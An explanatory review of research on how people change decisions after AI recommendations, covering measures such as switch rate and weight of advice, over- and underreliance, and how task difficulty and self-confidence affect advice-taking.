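# Task difficulty, self-confidence and changing a decision after an AI recommendation

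## How researchers measure a changed decision

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Some doctors work this way with diagnostic software, and some border officers with face recognition. If the person already holds a different view when the recommendation arrives, they have to keep it or give it up. Psychologists and computer scientists study what influences that choice, including task difficulty and the person's confidence in their judgement. They also study whether people become more or less accurate when they change their decisions.

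In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people each judged whether 40 pairs of photographs of unfamiliar faces showed the same person. An AI system (the agent) judged the same pairs. Participants saw the agent's answer only when it contradicted theirs, and then had to answer again. The agent was a real face-recognition model that got 92.5% of the pairs right. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not how often. They changed their answer in 43.58% of the disagreements.

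### The judge-advisor experiment

The face study follows the judge-advisor procedure, which Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced in 1995 to study advice between people. The participant first works on a problem alone and records an initial decision. They then receive advice from another person or, as in the studies discussed here, from an agent, and record a final decision, which may repeat the first. Because the problem stays the same, researchers attribute the difference between the two answers to the advice, although people may also improve just by looking at the problem twice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* by asking for a second answer without giving any advice in a fifth of their trials.

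Researchers add steps to this basic procedure to suit their question. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each participant 30 problems in a row. Participants stated their confidence along with each answer and saw the agent's confidence beside its recommendation. After each final decision, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the agent from 0 to 10.

When users choose between fixed options, researchers usually measure the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements in which the user changes to the agent's answer.

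switch rate = switches to the agent's answer / initial disagreements

The calculation includes only cases where the user initially disagreed with the AI, because a user who already agrees has nothing to switch to. In the face study, the percentages that Kokje and colleagues report imply 530 disagreements across all participants and 231 switches, so participants switched in 43.58% of disagreements (231 / 530).

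### Weight of advice for numerical estimates

A person who estimates a number can also move part of the way. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the user adopted it fully. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016) asked students to estimate flight distances between European cities. They give the example of Paris to Amsterdam, with an initial estimate of 400 km, advice of 500 km and a final estimate of 450 km. The weight is (450 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.5. It measures how far the estimate moved toward the advice, not whether it became more accurate. The true distance is 429 km, so the move cuts the error from 29 km to 21 km, but adopting the advice fully would have raised it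 to 71 km.

If the advice had also been 400 km, the denominator would have been zero and the weight undefined. A user who ignored the advice and a user who adopted it would both give 400 km as their final estimate, so researchers could not tell them apart. Researchers drop such cases. In *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, such cases made up 2.33% of answers. The loss is small but not always random. In part of *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, the advice was the correct answer, so the 2% of cases dropped were those in which the participant's first estimate was already correct.

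Some weights fall outside the range of 0 to 1. A final estimate of 520 km would overshoot the advice and give 1.2, and one of 380 km would move away from it and give −0.2. The convention is to truncate such weights by setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Häusser and colleagues reason that nobody has grounds to weigh advice at more than 100%, and they corrected 8% of their values. Their version of the formula uses absolute distances, so a move from 400 to 380 km would score 0.2, as if the user had followed the advice a little. Other researchers delete out-of-range cases instead.

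Truncation matters most when the advice lies close to the initial estimate, because the denominator is then tiny and a slip of the hand can produce a large ratio. Love and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of two colours in a display by moving a slider, and 26% of the weights fell below 0 or above 1. Truncation created tall peaks at exactly 0 and 1 that were absent from the raw values, which made it look as though many participants had either ignored the advice or adopted it completely.

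The peaks matter because an average weight can hide very different behaviour, which makes it hard to interpret unless researchers also show how the individual weights are spread. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. A person who ignores the advice in 70% of cases and adopts it fully in the other 30% averages 0.3, the same as someone who always moves 30% of the way towards it. Soll and Larrick (2009) drew attention to this problem, reporting that people revise their estimates either by choosing one of the two numbers or by averaging them. Most participants in the slider study, by contrast, seem to have moved a fairly steady fraction of the distance. Love and colleagues suggest that feedback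 after every trial and a uniform task may encourage steady averaging. They do not conclude that the earlier result was an artefact, since only 4.6% of the earlier weights had fallen outside the range.

### Right and wrong changes

Neither measure shows whether a change was good. In a task with two options, exactly one party is right when the person and the AI disagree, so there are four possible outcomes. The last column gives the number of cases of each outcome in the face study, calculated from the published percentages.

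| Initial decision | Agent's recommendation | What the user does | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Appropriate reliance | 200 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Underreliance | 138 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Appropriate reliance | 161 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance | 31 |

Overreliance is following the agent when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the agent when it is right and the user is wrong. Appropriate reliance is following right advice and overruling wrong advice. The face-matching participants switched in 59% of the disagreements where the agent was right and 16% of those where it was wrong, so they distinguished good advice from bad to a considerable degree. The overall switch rate of 43.58% does not show this difference.

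Two groups can have the same switch rate but very different accuracy. Suppose each group disagrees with the agent 100 times, and the agent is right in 50 of those cases. Group A switches 40 times when the agent is right and 10 times when it is wrong. Group B switches 10 times when the agent is right and 40 times when it is wrong. Both groups have a switch rate of 50%, but Group A ends up with 80 correct answers out of 100 and Group B with 20.

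In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had people predict either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants who received advice from five AI models at once switched to the majority recommendation at an average rate of 40% in both tasks. However, participants who started with the right answer kept it against a wrong majority 73% of the time in the reoffending task and 61% in the dating task. This gap is suggestive at most, because individuals varied widely and accuracy after a disagreement was nearly the same in both tasks (49% and 47%).

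Appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the agent presented its advice. But the experimenters found no sign that explanations affected people's use of right advice and wrong advice differently. If an agent is usually right, people can produce a gain like this by following its advice slightly more often, whether or not it is right.

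Published rates of overreliance are also difficult to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Kokje and colleagues report the 31 harmful switches in the face study as 0.9% of all trials. The same switches are 6% of all disagreements, the denominator in a formula that Raees and Papangelis (2026) list in their review of 22 studies, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They are 16% of the disagreements in which the agent was wrong, the denominator in Srinivasan and Thomason's definition. The last figure is the most informative about users, since the other two shrink whenever the agent makes fewer mistakes.

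Researchers also disagree about how to count cases in which the user and the agent independently make the same mistake, which happened 66 times in the face study. Some count a shared error as overreliance, while others leave it out because the advice didn't change the decision.

### Difficulty, confidence and trust

Task difficulty is how likely people are to get an item wrong without help. Researchers can measure it by counting errors. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, put the average person's error rate on unfamiliar face pairs at 10–30%, depending on the test. Researchers can also set the difficulty themselves, as in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, where participants judged striped patterns at eleven levels. Perceived difficulty is how hard the item feels to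 the person doing it, which only that person can report. It can differ from the measured difficulty. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people were over-confident on difficult face pairs when they saw only the system's yes-or-no decision.

Researchers measure two kinds of self-confidence. One is the belief that a particular answer is right, which participants in *Algorithm, expert, or both?* rated from 0 to 100 after every initial decision. The other is the belief that one is good at this kind of task, which Carragher and colleagues measured by asking people to estimate their own accuracy at matching faces. Someone who thinks they are good at matching faces may still be unsure about one blurred photograph, so a study of general confidence does not establish what people do when they doubt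 their answer on a single item.

When researchers ask about confidence matters as much as how they word the question. Tsuchiya and Baba recorded confidence both before and after the advice. Kokje and colleagues asked only after the final decision, and only when there had been a disagreement. Their ratings measure how sure people felt after switching or holding firm, so they can't be used to tell whether low confidence beforehand had led people to switch.

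Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A person who claims 80% confidence in each of fifty answers is well calibrated on those answers if forty are right, and overconfident if only thirty are. The term also applies to agents. Srinivasan and Thomason built one simulated agent whose displayed confidence matched its accuracy and another whose displayed confidence exceeded its accuracy.

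Trust in the agent is the user's belief that its advice is good. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adds to this definition a willingness to accept vulnerability to the other party. Reliance is what the user does with the advice. A user may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis point out. Even people's own reports of how much they rely on an agent only loosely predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such reports correlated at 0.425 with following the agent's recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Some researchers, including Love and colleagues, treat movement towards the advice as itself a measure of trust. This usage is common, but it prevents researchers from asking whether belief and behaviour diverge.

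All of these measures of change depend on an initial decision, which people outside the laboratory often never record. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, modelled their experiments on passport control, where an officer checks the verdict of an automated system. Their participants saw the label "same" or "different" alongside the faces. Researchers can count errors and agreement in such a design, but not switches, because a person who agrees with the label might have given the same answer without it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an initial answer. Most of the evidence on switching therefore comes from people who had already committed to an answer, which may itself affect how they treat the advice.

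## When changing one's decision is justified

Researchers need the correct answer to label a decision as overreliance or underreliance, but the user does not have it when deciding. The user can only consider how likely they and the agent each are to be right. Switching is justified when the agent is more likely to be right than the user, given that the two disagree. A justified switch can still lead to a wrong answer.

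### The benchmark for two options

Take a question with two possible answers. The user is right with probability p and the agent with probability q. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. A disagreement can then arise in two ways. With probability q(1 − p), the agent is right and the user wrong. With probability p(1 − q), the user is right and the agent wrong. The chance that the agent is right, once the two have disagreed, is therefore

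P(agent right | disagreement) = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

Switching is justified when this chance is above one half, which requires q(1 − p) > p(1 − q). Expanding both sides gives q − pq > p − pq, which simplifies to q > p. The user should therefore switch if the agent is more accurate on this item, and otherwise keep the initial decision.

| Item | User right (p) | Agent right (q) | Disagreements per 100 items | Of these, agent right | Chance that the agent is right |
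|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the user | 0.95 | 0.80 | 23 | 4 | 0.17 |
| Hard for the user | 0.60 | 0.80 | 44 | 32 | 0.73 |
| Hard for both | 0.60 | 0.55 | 49 | 22 | 0.45 |

An agent that is right four times out of five is probably wrong when it contradicts the user on the easy item, because this user hardly ever makes a mistake there. On the item that only the user finds hard, the same agent is right in almost three disagreements out of four. A user who applied the rule perfectly would never switch on the easy item and would switch at every disagreement on the hard one, which would raise accuracy on the hard item from 60% to 80%. Switching more often on hard items is therefore not in itself overreliance.

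Difficulty for the user does not justify switching by itself either, because it matters only relative to difficulty for the agent. The user is no better at the item that is hard for both, but the agent is now worse than the user, so the user should keep the initial decision.

Even someone who follows the rule perfectly will make what researchers count as errors of reliance. On the hard item, the user switches in all 44 disagreements, and 12 of those switches replace a right answer with a wrong one. On the easy item, the user keeps their original answer in all 23 disagreements and rejects right advice in 4 of them. Researchers can't tell from a count of bad outcomes how many the user could have avoided.

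*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates avoidable losses by their cause. It compares the user with a rational decision-maker who must switch to the AI's recommendation equally often, but does so in the disagreements where switching has the highest expected gain. If the user scores lower, the user switched in the wrong cases. If the rational decision-maker would score even higher when free to choose how often to switch, the user also switched too often or too rarely.

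The rule applies to each item separately, so average accuracy can be a poor guide to whether switching is justified. Suppose that half of a user's items are like the easy one in the table and half are like the one that only the user finds hard. On average, the user is then right 77.5% of the time and the agent 80%. A user who knew only these averages would always switch and be right 80% of the time. Switching only on the hard items would raise this to 87.5%, but the user would have to be able to tell the two kinds of item apart.

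Users may also notice signs that a particular piece of advice is good or bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats advice-taking as a problem of telling right advice from wrong, and its model includes two rates. One is the share of right advice that users accept when they are wrong (H), and the other is the share of wrong advice that they accept when they are right (F). Compared with never switching, accuracy changes by

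change in accuracy = q(1 − p) × H − p(1 − q) × F

If users cannot tell right advice from wrong, H equals F and the rule is again to switch when q exceeds p. If they can, some switching can improve their accuracy even when the agent is less accurate than they are. In the face study, H was 59% and F was 16%. At those rates, on the item that is hard for both user and agent, the user would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 60% alone and 55% for the agent. On the easy item, the user's accuracy would fall from 95% to about 94%, because advice to switch is rarely right there. The calculation assumes that people recognise bad advice equally well on easy and hard items, which may not be true.

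Participants in the face study benefited from switching selectively. The published figures imply that 88.3% of their initial decisions and 93.2% of their final ones were correct. If they had always followed the agent, they would have matched its accuracy of 92.5%, which is only 23 fewer correct answers out of 3,440.

### When both parties make the same mistakes

The assumption that a person's errors are independent of the agent's can fail, as it did in the face study. Participants made 404 initial errors and the agent made 258. If these errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on the same trial about 30 times, but this happened 66 times. Some pairs of photographs were probably difficult for both, for instance because two different people looked very alike.

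If the user is right with probability p, the agent is right with probability q, and both are wrong with probability b, then the user alone is wrong with probability (1 − p) − b and the agent alone with probability (1 − q) − b. Shared errors reduce both probabilities by the same amount, so switching without any further clue still makes the user more likely to be right only if q exceeds p. They also affect how often the two disagree and how much the user can learn from a disagreement.

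On the item that only the user finds hard, the user and the agent would both be wrong in 8 of 100 cases if their errors were independent. Suppose that they are both wrong in 14 cases instead. Disagreements then fall from 44 to 32, and the agent is right in 26 of them, or 81% rather than 73%. Advice that contradicts the user is therefore more trustworthy but less frequent. Even a user who always picked the right side in a disagreement could reach only 86% accuracy instead of 92%, because both answers are wrong in 14 cases.

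Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. On this item, an answer that both parties give is right 86% of the time with independent errors and 79% of the time with the additional shared errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses what happens when people overlook this and count the same evidence twice by treating the agent's agreement as independent confirmation. The analysis is mathematical and does not establish how many people make this mistake, but judge-advisor experiments that concentrate on disagreements would not detect it.

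### Easy for people, hard for models

People and machines tend to err on the same items when both find those items difficult. But they often find different items difficult, so users cannot infer the agent's accuracy from how easy an item feels to them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 large language models on 544 prompts chosen to be easy for people. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

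The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the prompts into families of four close variants and required a model to be right consistently across the variants and repeated tries. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%. A user who has seen an agent answer one question correctly therefore has limited reason to assume that it will correctly answer a close variant, or even the same question asked again.

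Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, partly because 316 of the test's 544 prompts (58%) include an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failed attempts at other visual tasks and also found that perception was the largest cause, at 53%, while faulty reasoning accounted for only 5%.

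Kelly and colleagues built their families from prompts that at least one of five models had already failed, so their test shows that strong models can fail on easy items, but not how often they do in ordinary use. Even rare failures matter when deciding whether to switch, however, if people hardly ever fail on the same items. Suppose a user is right 99% of the time on a simple two-option visual question and the agent is right 97% of the time. When they disagree, the agent is right only about a quarter of the time.

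The gap can be far wider. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual items, most of which require looking back and forth across an image. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models in that comparison, solved 10.6%. Newer models may do better. Many such items have more than two possible answers, so the user and the agent can disagree and both be wrong. This makes the agent's chance of being right after a disagreement lower than the two-option formula gives, but the user should still compare q with p.

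### How close people come to the best use of advice

Users who estimate a quantity do not have to choose between two answers, because they can combine them. If neither party tends to err in one direction and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

best weight = user's error variance / (user's error variance + agent's error variance)

If both parties are equally accurate, the best weight on the agent's recommendation is 0.5. If the agent's typical error is twice the user's, its error variance (the average squared error) is four times as large, and the best weight is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. The best weight on a less accurate agent is still above zero here, because its errors partly cancel the user's.

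Shared errors reduce this benefit. If the user's and the agent's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the agent in the last example falls from 0.2 to zero. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the general condition under which advice improves numerical forecasts. As the errors become more correlated, the agent must be more accurate or the user's own forecasts must be noisier for advice to help.

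Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, compared people with a benchmark of this kind in two experiments with 89 participants in total. Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, in which some dots moved in a common direction and the rest appeared at random. They marked the direction and stated how likely they were to be right, meaning within 10 degrees of the true direction. They then saw an artificial agent's answer and confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct direction.

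Each participant worked with seven agents, for 54 trials each. The experimenters modelled the agents on the participant's own earlier performance and changed one feature at a time:

- Two agents differed in accuracy, by 20 percentage points above or below the participant's.
- Two differed in average confidence, again by 20 points in either direction, but were as accurate as the participant.
- Two differed in metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One agent's confidence was a strong clue to whether it was right, and the other's was no clue at all.
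- One matched the participant on all three features.

Zonca and colleagues calculated the best possible final decision on each trial with a Bayesian network, a model that infers the most probable cause of the evidence it is given. The evidence was both answers and both confidence ratings. The model combined these with estimates of each party's accuracy, average confidence and metacognitive sensitivity from earlier trials to calculate the most probable direction of the dots. After each trial, it used the correct answer to update its estimates. The model had the same information as the participant, so any gap between their decisions reflects how the participant used that information.

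In Experiment 1, advice raised average accuracy from 42% to 51%. The average influence of the advice, which Zonca and colleagues calculate in much the same way as the weight of advice, was 0.36. The seven agents were on average about as accurate as the participants, so the reference value was 0.5, and participants moved too little towards the advice.

Participants' caution led to the largest shortfall when they worked with the most accurate agent. They gained 16 points with its help, more than with any other agent, but finished 6 points below the agent's own accuracy and 12 points below the benchmark. They would have done better by copying it every time, and better still by combining its answers with their own in the best way. The next largest shortfall, 8 points, was with the agent that had high metacognitive sensitivity. With the least accurate agent, participants' accuracy did not change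 noticeably and was within a point of the benchmark.

Participants gave more weight to more accurate agents, but the adjustment was only about a third as large as the benchmark required. They also gave more weight to agents with higher average confidence, which was a mistake because those agents were no more accurate. They made too little use of changes in an agent's confidence from trial to trial, even though they used changes in their own confidence almost as much as they should have.

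### Why knowing both accuracies was not enough

Egocentric discounting means giving one's own opinion more weight relative to advice than its accuracy warrants. The pooled averages of Bailey and colleagues, all below 0.5, are consistent with this familiar result but do not prove it, since a poor adviser deserves less than equal weight. The dot experiment is stronger evidence because the experimenters controlled the agents' accuracy.

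Participants in Experiment 1 discounted the most accurate agent's advice even though they correctly identified that agent as better than themselves, so a belief that they were better than the agent does not seem to explain the discounting. They did overestimate their own accuracy, putting it at 55% on average when it was 46%, but they overestimated the agents' accuracy just as much, putting it at 56%.

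Experiment 2 tested the role of knowledge more directly. Before each set of trials, a new group of participants saw their own and the agent's accuracy, average confidence and metacognitive sensitivity. The results barely changed, which ruled out slow learning about the agent as the main cause of the shortfall. Influence averaged 0.35, accuracy rose from 43% to 53%, and with the most accurate agent, participants still finished 10 points below the benchmark. Zonca and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the experiments in how close participants came to the best weight. Their margin of error rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

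The information helped participants respond more appropriately when the agent was more confident than they were. It also reduced their overconfidence. Their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 23 points in Experiment 1 and by 16 in Experiment 2.

Zonca and colleagues conclude that participants' difficulty lies in using the information. They describe two errors, the first of which is egocentric discounting, where participants give too little weight to advice from every agent. The second, which they call a global-to-local deficit, is a failure to turn general knowledge about an agent into a large enough adjustment on a particular trial. A participant who knows that the agent is 20 points more accurate must still work out how far to move a line on the screen, given two answers and two confidence ratings. The experimenters explained how to read the figures but not how to use them. The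 two errors describe the data well, but the experiments do not reveal the mental process behind the results.

An earlier paper, *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, describes two possible reasons why people adjust too little after receiving advice. They may anchor on their first estimate, which makes them think less about the advice. They also know their own reasons but not the adviser's, so their own view seems better supported. Both causes would remain after people learn how accurate they and the adviser are. In the dot task, participants saw the movement themselves, but the agent gave them only a line and a confidence rating.

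Participants varied widely around these averages. Those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely came closer to the benchmark, and overconfident participants fell further short. When Zonca and colleagues divided participants into three groups by closeness to the benchmark, the lowest group gained only 0 to 2 points from most agents, while the highest gained 13 points on average. We would expect some difference because the benchmark is designed to maximise accuracy, but the size of the gap shows that advice can be very useful to some users and nearly worthless to others.

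This kind of laboratory task allows an exact benchmark only because it removes much of what makes real decisions difficult. Participants learned the correct answer within seconds, hundreds of times, whereas a doctor may learn it months later or never. Each agent performed at a steady level throughout its set of trials, while a real system may do well on one kind of case and badly on another. The agents gave no reasons for their answers, and a wrong answer cost participants at most a little money. The benchmark also does not account for the mental effort of weighing several clues at once, so a person who falls short of it may still be balancing effort and accuracy reasonably.

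The experiments also do not show whether people gave advice more weight when the dots were hard to read. Participants were less accurate and less confident on the harder trials, but the analyses of influence compare agents and confidence ratings, not easy and hard displays.

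## Whether harder tasks produce more changed decisions

One might expect people to change their answers more often on hard tasks, since they have more reason to want help with them. The usual source for this idea is *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2007) by Francesca Gino and Don Moore, who studied advice between people. They concluded that people give advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones.

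### The claim that people overweight advice on hard tasks

Gino and Moore ran two judge-advisor experiments. Participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and could revise their estimate after seeing another participant's. The photographs were sharp in the easy condition and blurred in the hard one. Gino and Moore reported the same pattern whether participants received the advice automatically or had to seek it out.

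Relying more on advice when the photographs are blurred may be a mistake, depending on the adviser. An adviser who sees the same blurred photograph also guesses less accurately. Suppose that each party's typical error is 5 kg on sharp photographs and 10 kg on blurred ones, and that their errors are independent. The best weight of advice is then 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5 for sharp photographs and 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5 for blurred ones, so participants have no reason to change how much they rely on the adviser.

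Blur may reduce an AI agent's accuracy less than a person's. If the agent's typical error stayed at 5 kg while the user's rose to 10 kg, the best weight to give its advice would rise to 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, and the user would be right to rely more on advice for the blurred photographs. Even if Gino and Moore were right about advice between people, their conclusion would apply to an AI agent only if the agent also did worse on the hard items.

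It is also hard to know how far to trust the original finding. Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's co-authors record the origin of the data in their joint papers. Moore reports there that, for both experiments, Gino was involved in collecting the data, and that he never had access to the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the published results. In a statement last updated on 25 November 2024, he says he believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data. He also links to a replication that failed to confirm the results and says that he is "unsure what to think about the truth or replicability of the paper's claims".

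Moore's answers cover who handled the data and what he holds himself, but they do not establish that the data are wrong. The failed replication counts against the finding, but Moore gives no details of its design or size, and it may have been too small to detect a real effect.

Bailey and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper in their meta-analysis as evidence that people take more advice when a decision is difficult. Experiments that used an artificial agent provide better evidence about advice from AI.

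### Why people may switch more on hard items

Herse, Vitale and Williams ran an online experiment in which participants worked with a recommender agent on easy and hard stimuli. The agent displayed a disclaimer, asked the user for more information, or did neither. In all three conditions, participants switched from their initial decision to the agent's recommendation more often when the stimulus was hard. The disclaimer and the request could also affect decisions and trust, but the direction and size of the effect depended on which feature the agent used and how hard the stimulus was.

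The pattern appeared in all three conditions, so it is unlikely to come from one peculiar feature of the interface. People might switch more on hard items because they become more willing to follow any advice, or because they become better at recognising when the advice is right. Herse and colleagues analysed the decisions with signal detection theory, which separates these two possibilities.

A radar operator deciding whether a faint mark on the screen is an aircraft illustrates the theory. An operator who reports every mark catches nearly all the aircraft but raises many false alarms, while a more cautious one raises fewer false alarms but misses some aircraft. Both may be equally good at telling aircraft from noise and differ only in how readily they report an aircraft. Researchers call the ability to tell the two apart "discrimination" and the general readiness to say yes or no "response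 bias".

Herse and colleagues applied this method both to participants' decisions about the stimuli and to their decisions with the agent. *Beyond AI advice* uses the same theory for advice-taking, with discrimination as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and response bias as the general tendency to take advice. The standard formulas use H and F, the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice that contradicts them:

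discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The face study's rates of 59% and 16% give a discrimination of about 1.2, where 0 would mean participants could not tell right advice from wrong. Their response bias was about 0.4, and a positive value means people are reluctant to take advice.

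If people lost this reluctance on hard items, so that their response bias fell to 0 but their discrimination stayed the same, they would accept 73% of correct advice and 27% of wrong advice. If they were right 60% of the time on their own and the agent was right 80% of the time, their final accuracy would rise from 77% to 80%. But if they also lost their reluctance on easy items, which they got right 95% of the time on their own, their final accuracy on those items would fall from 94% to 93%.

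The switch rate can also rise without any change in discrimination or response bias. People make more mistakes on hard items, so the agent is right in a larger share of the disagreements, and people accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. The table uses the rates from the face study to compare an easy item with a hard one. The agent is right 80% of the time on both, and its errors are independent of the user's.

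| | Easy for the user | Hard for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User right before advice | 95% | 60% |
| Disagreements per 100 items | 23 | 44 |
| Disagreements in which the agent is right | 4 | 32 |
| Switches to right advice (59%) | 2.4 | 18.9 |
| Switches to wrong advice (16%) | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Switch rate | 23% | 47% |

The switch rate doubles even though the user treats right and wrong advice exactly as before. Changed decisions nearly quadruple, from about 5 to 21 per 100 items, because disagreements also become more common. Most changes on the hard item are corrections, while most on the easy item are new mistakes.

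A higher switch rate on hard items is therefore weak evidence that difficulty makes people more open to advice. Researchers can test this by comparing H and F on easy and hard items. If both are higher on hard items, people are more willing to switch on those items, whether or not the advice is right.

### When the agent also finds the task harder

The calculation above assumes that the agent is equally accurate on easy and hard items. In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) studied an agent whose accuracy differed between the two. Participants saw a map of a fictional city with 2,000 social media posts and had up to ten minutes to tag those that mentioned illness, in order to trace an epidemic. About 36% of the posts were relevant in the easy version and about 9% in the hard version. Once a participant had tagged three posts, the system suggested ten others, and it updated its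 suggestions after every further tag.

The harder version slowed people down. Participants who worked without AI tagged a median of 70 posts in the easy version and 50 in the hard one. Among the 307 participants who received suggestions, those with the easy version used them 50% of the time and those with the hard version 57%. Participants counted as using the suggestions when the next post they tagged or marked as irrelevant was one the system had just suggested.

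Ha and colleagues describe this effect as small. Difficulty accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in how much participants used the suggestions. Their test statistic implies that, with one participant picked at random from each group, there is about a 57% chance that the one with the hard version used suggestions more, compared with 50% if difficulty made no difference. Some participants also saw the keyword that most influenced each suggestion, the system's confidence in the suggestion, or both, but this had no measurable effect on use.

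Participants used the suggestions more in the hard version, even though the suggestions were less accurate there. Ha and colleagues see this as a sign of overreliance, but it may have been sensible. Opening posts at random would turn up a relevant one about one time in three in the easy version and one in eleven in the hard version, so less accurate suggestions could still be much better than searching alone. Participants could also search and filter the posts, so the difference in practice was probably smaller. Those who received suggestions found more relevant posts overall than those who worked without AI.

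Ha and colleagues also measured the share of accepted suggestions that were irrelevant. It was low in both versions, but about twice as high in the hard one (2.97%) as in the easy one (1.45%).

This difference could arise even if participants were equally careful in both versions, because the system made more irrelevant suggestions in the hard one. Suppose people accept every relevant suggestion and mistake one in ten irrelevant ones for relevant. If 10 of 100 suggestions are irrelevant, people accept 91, of which 1 is irrelevant (1.1%). If 20 are irrelevant, people accept 82, of which 2 are irrelevant (2.4%). The measured overreliance more than doubles, although people are just as careful. To compare carefulness, researchers would need to divide the number of irrelevant suggestions that participants accepted by the number of irrelevant suggestions they considered.

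Greater trust does not seem to explain the heavier use. Participants with the hard version reported slightly less trust in the system than those with the easy version, although Ha and colleagues had expected them to report more. Within each version, participants who trusted the system more tended to use it more, but the correlation was weak (0.31 in the easy version and 0.25 in the hard one).

The experiment also measures whether participants used suggestions, not whether they changed their decisions, because they never recorded a decision about a post before the system suggested it.

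### Different ways to make a task hard

Experimenters make tasks harder in several ways. Gino and Moore blurred their photographs, and Zonca and colleagues added randomly appearing dots in their experiment with moving dots. Both methods reduce the quality of the evidence, so people may remain unsure however hard they try. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021), Bogert, Schecter and Watson instead varied the size of a crowd in a photograph and found that people relied more on an algorithm's advice when the crowd was larger.

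In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants had to find the correct path through a maze, and the hard mazes measured 50 by 50 squares. A larger maze takes more effort to search, but all the information needed to solve it is on the screen, so a patient person might solve it without a mistake. Someone looking at a blurred photograph, by contrast, cannot get a better answer just by working longer. People may follow an AI through a large maze because checking its answer is tedious, even if they are sure they could find the path themselves.

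These methods also differ in what they do to the quality of the advice, which determines whether people should rely on it more.

| Study | What makes the task harder | Is the advice also worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Gino and Moore | Blurred photographs | Yes, if the adviser sees the same blur |
| Bogert and colleagues | Larger crowds | Not necessarily; the effect persisted after controls for advice quality |
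| *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* | Larger mazes | No, its quality stays the same |
| Ha and colleagues | A smaller share of relevant posts | Yes |

When crowds are larger, people are justified in relying more on advice if their own estimates get worse and the advice does not. When photographs are blurred and the blur impairs the adviser as much as the person, relying more on advice could be a mistake. Averaging the results of such experiments would therefore do little to show whether difficulty makes people use advice better or worse.

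When people estimate numbers, harder tasks can produce larger revisions even if people give the advice the same weight, because their initial estimates are usually further from it. Suppose a person guesses 45 for a crowd of 50 and 350 for a crowd of 500, and the advice is correct both times, so the guesses are 5 and 150 away from it. If the person gives the advice a weight of 0.3 in both cases, the first estimate moves by 1.5 people and the second by 45, which is thirty times as much.

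The weight of advice corrects for this by dividing the movement by the distance, but the distance can also affect how people judge the advice. A recommendation far from a person's own estimate may look like a mistake, and in experiments on advice between people, the weight of advice fell as the distance grew. This would hide some of the effect of difficulty. But people may also take a large distance as a sign that their first guess was poor, which would make the effect of difficulty look larger than it is.

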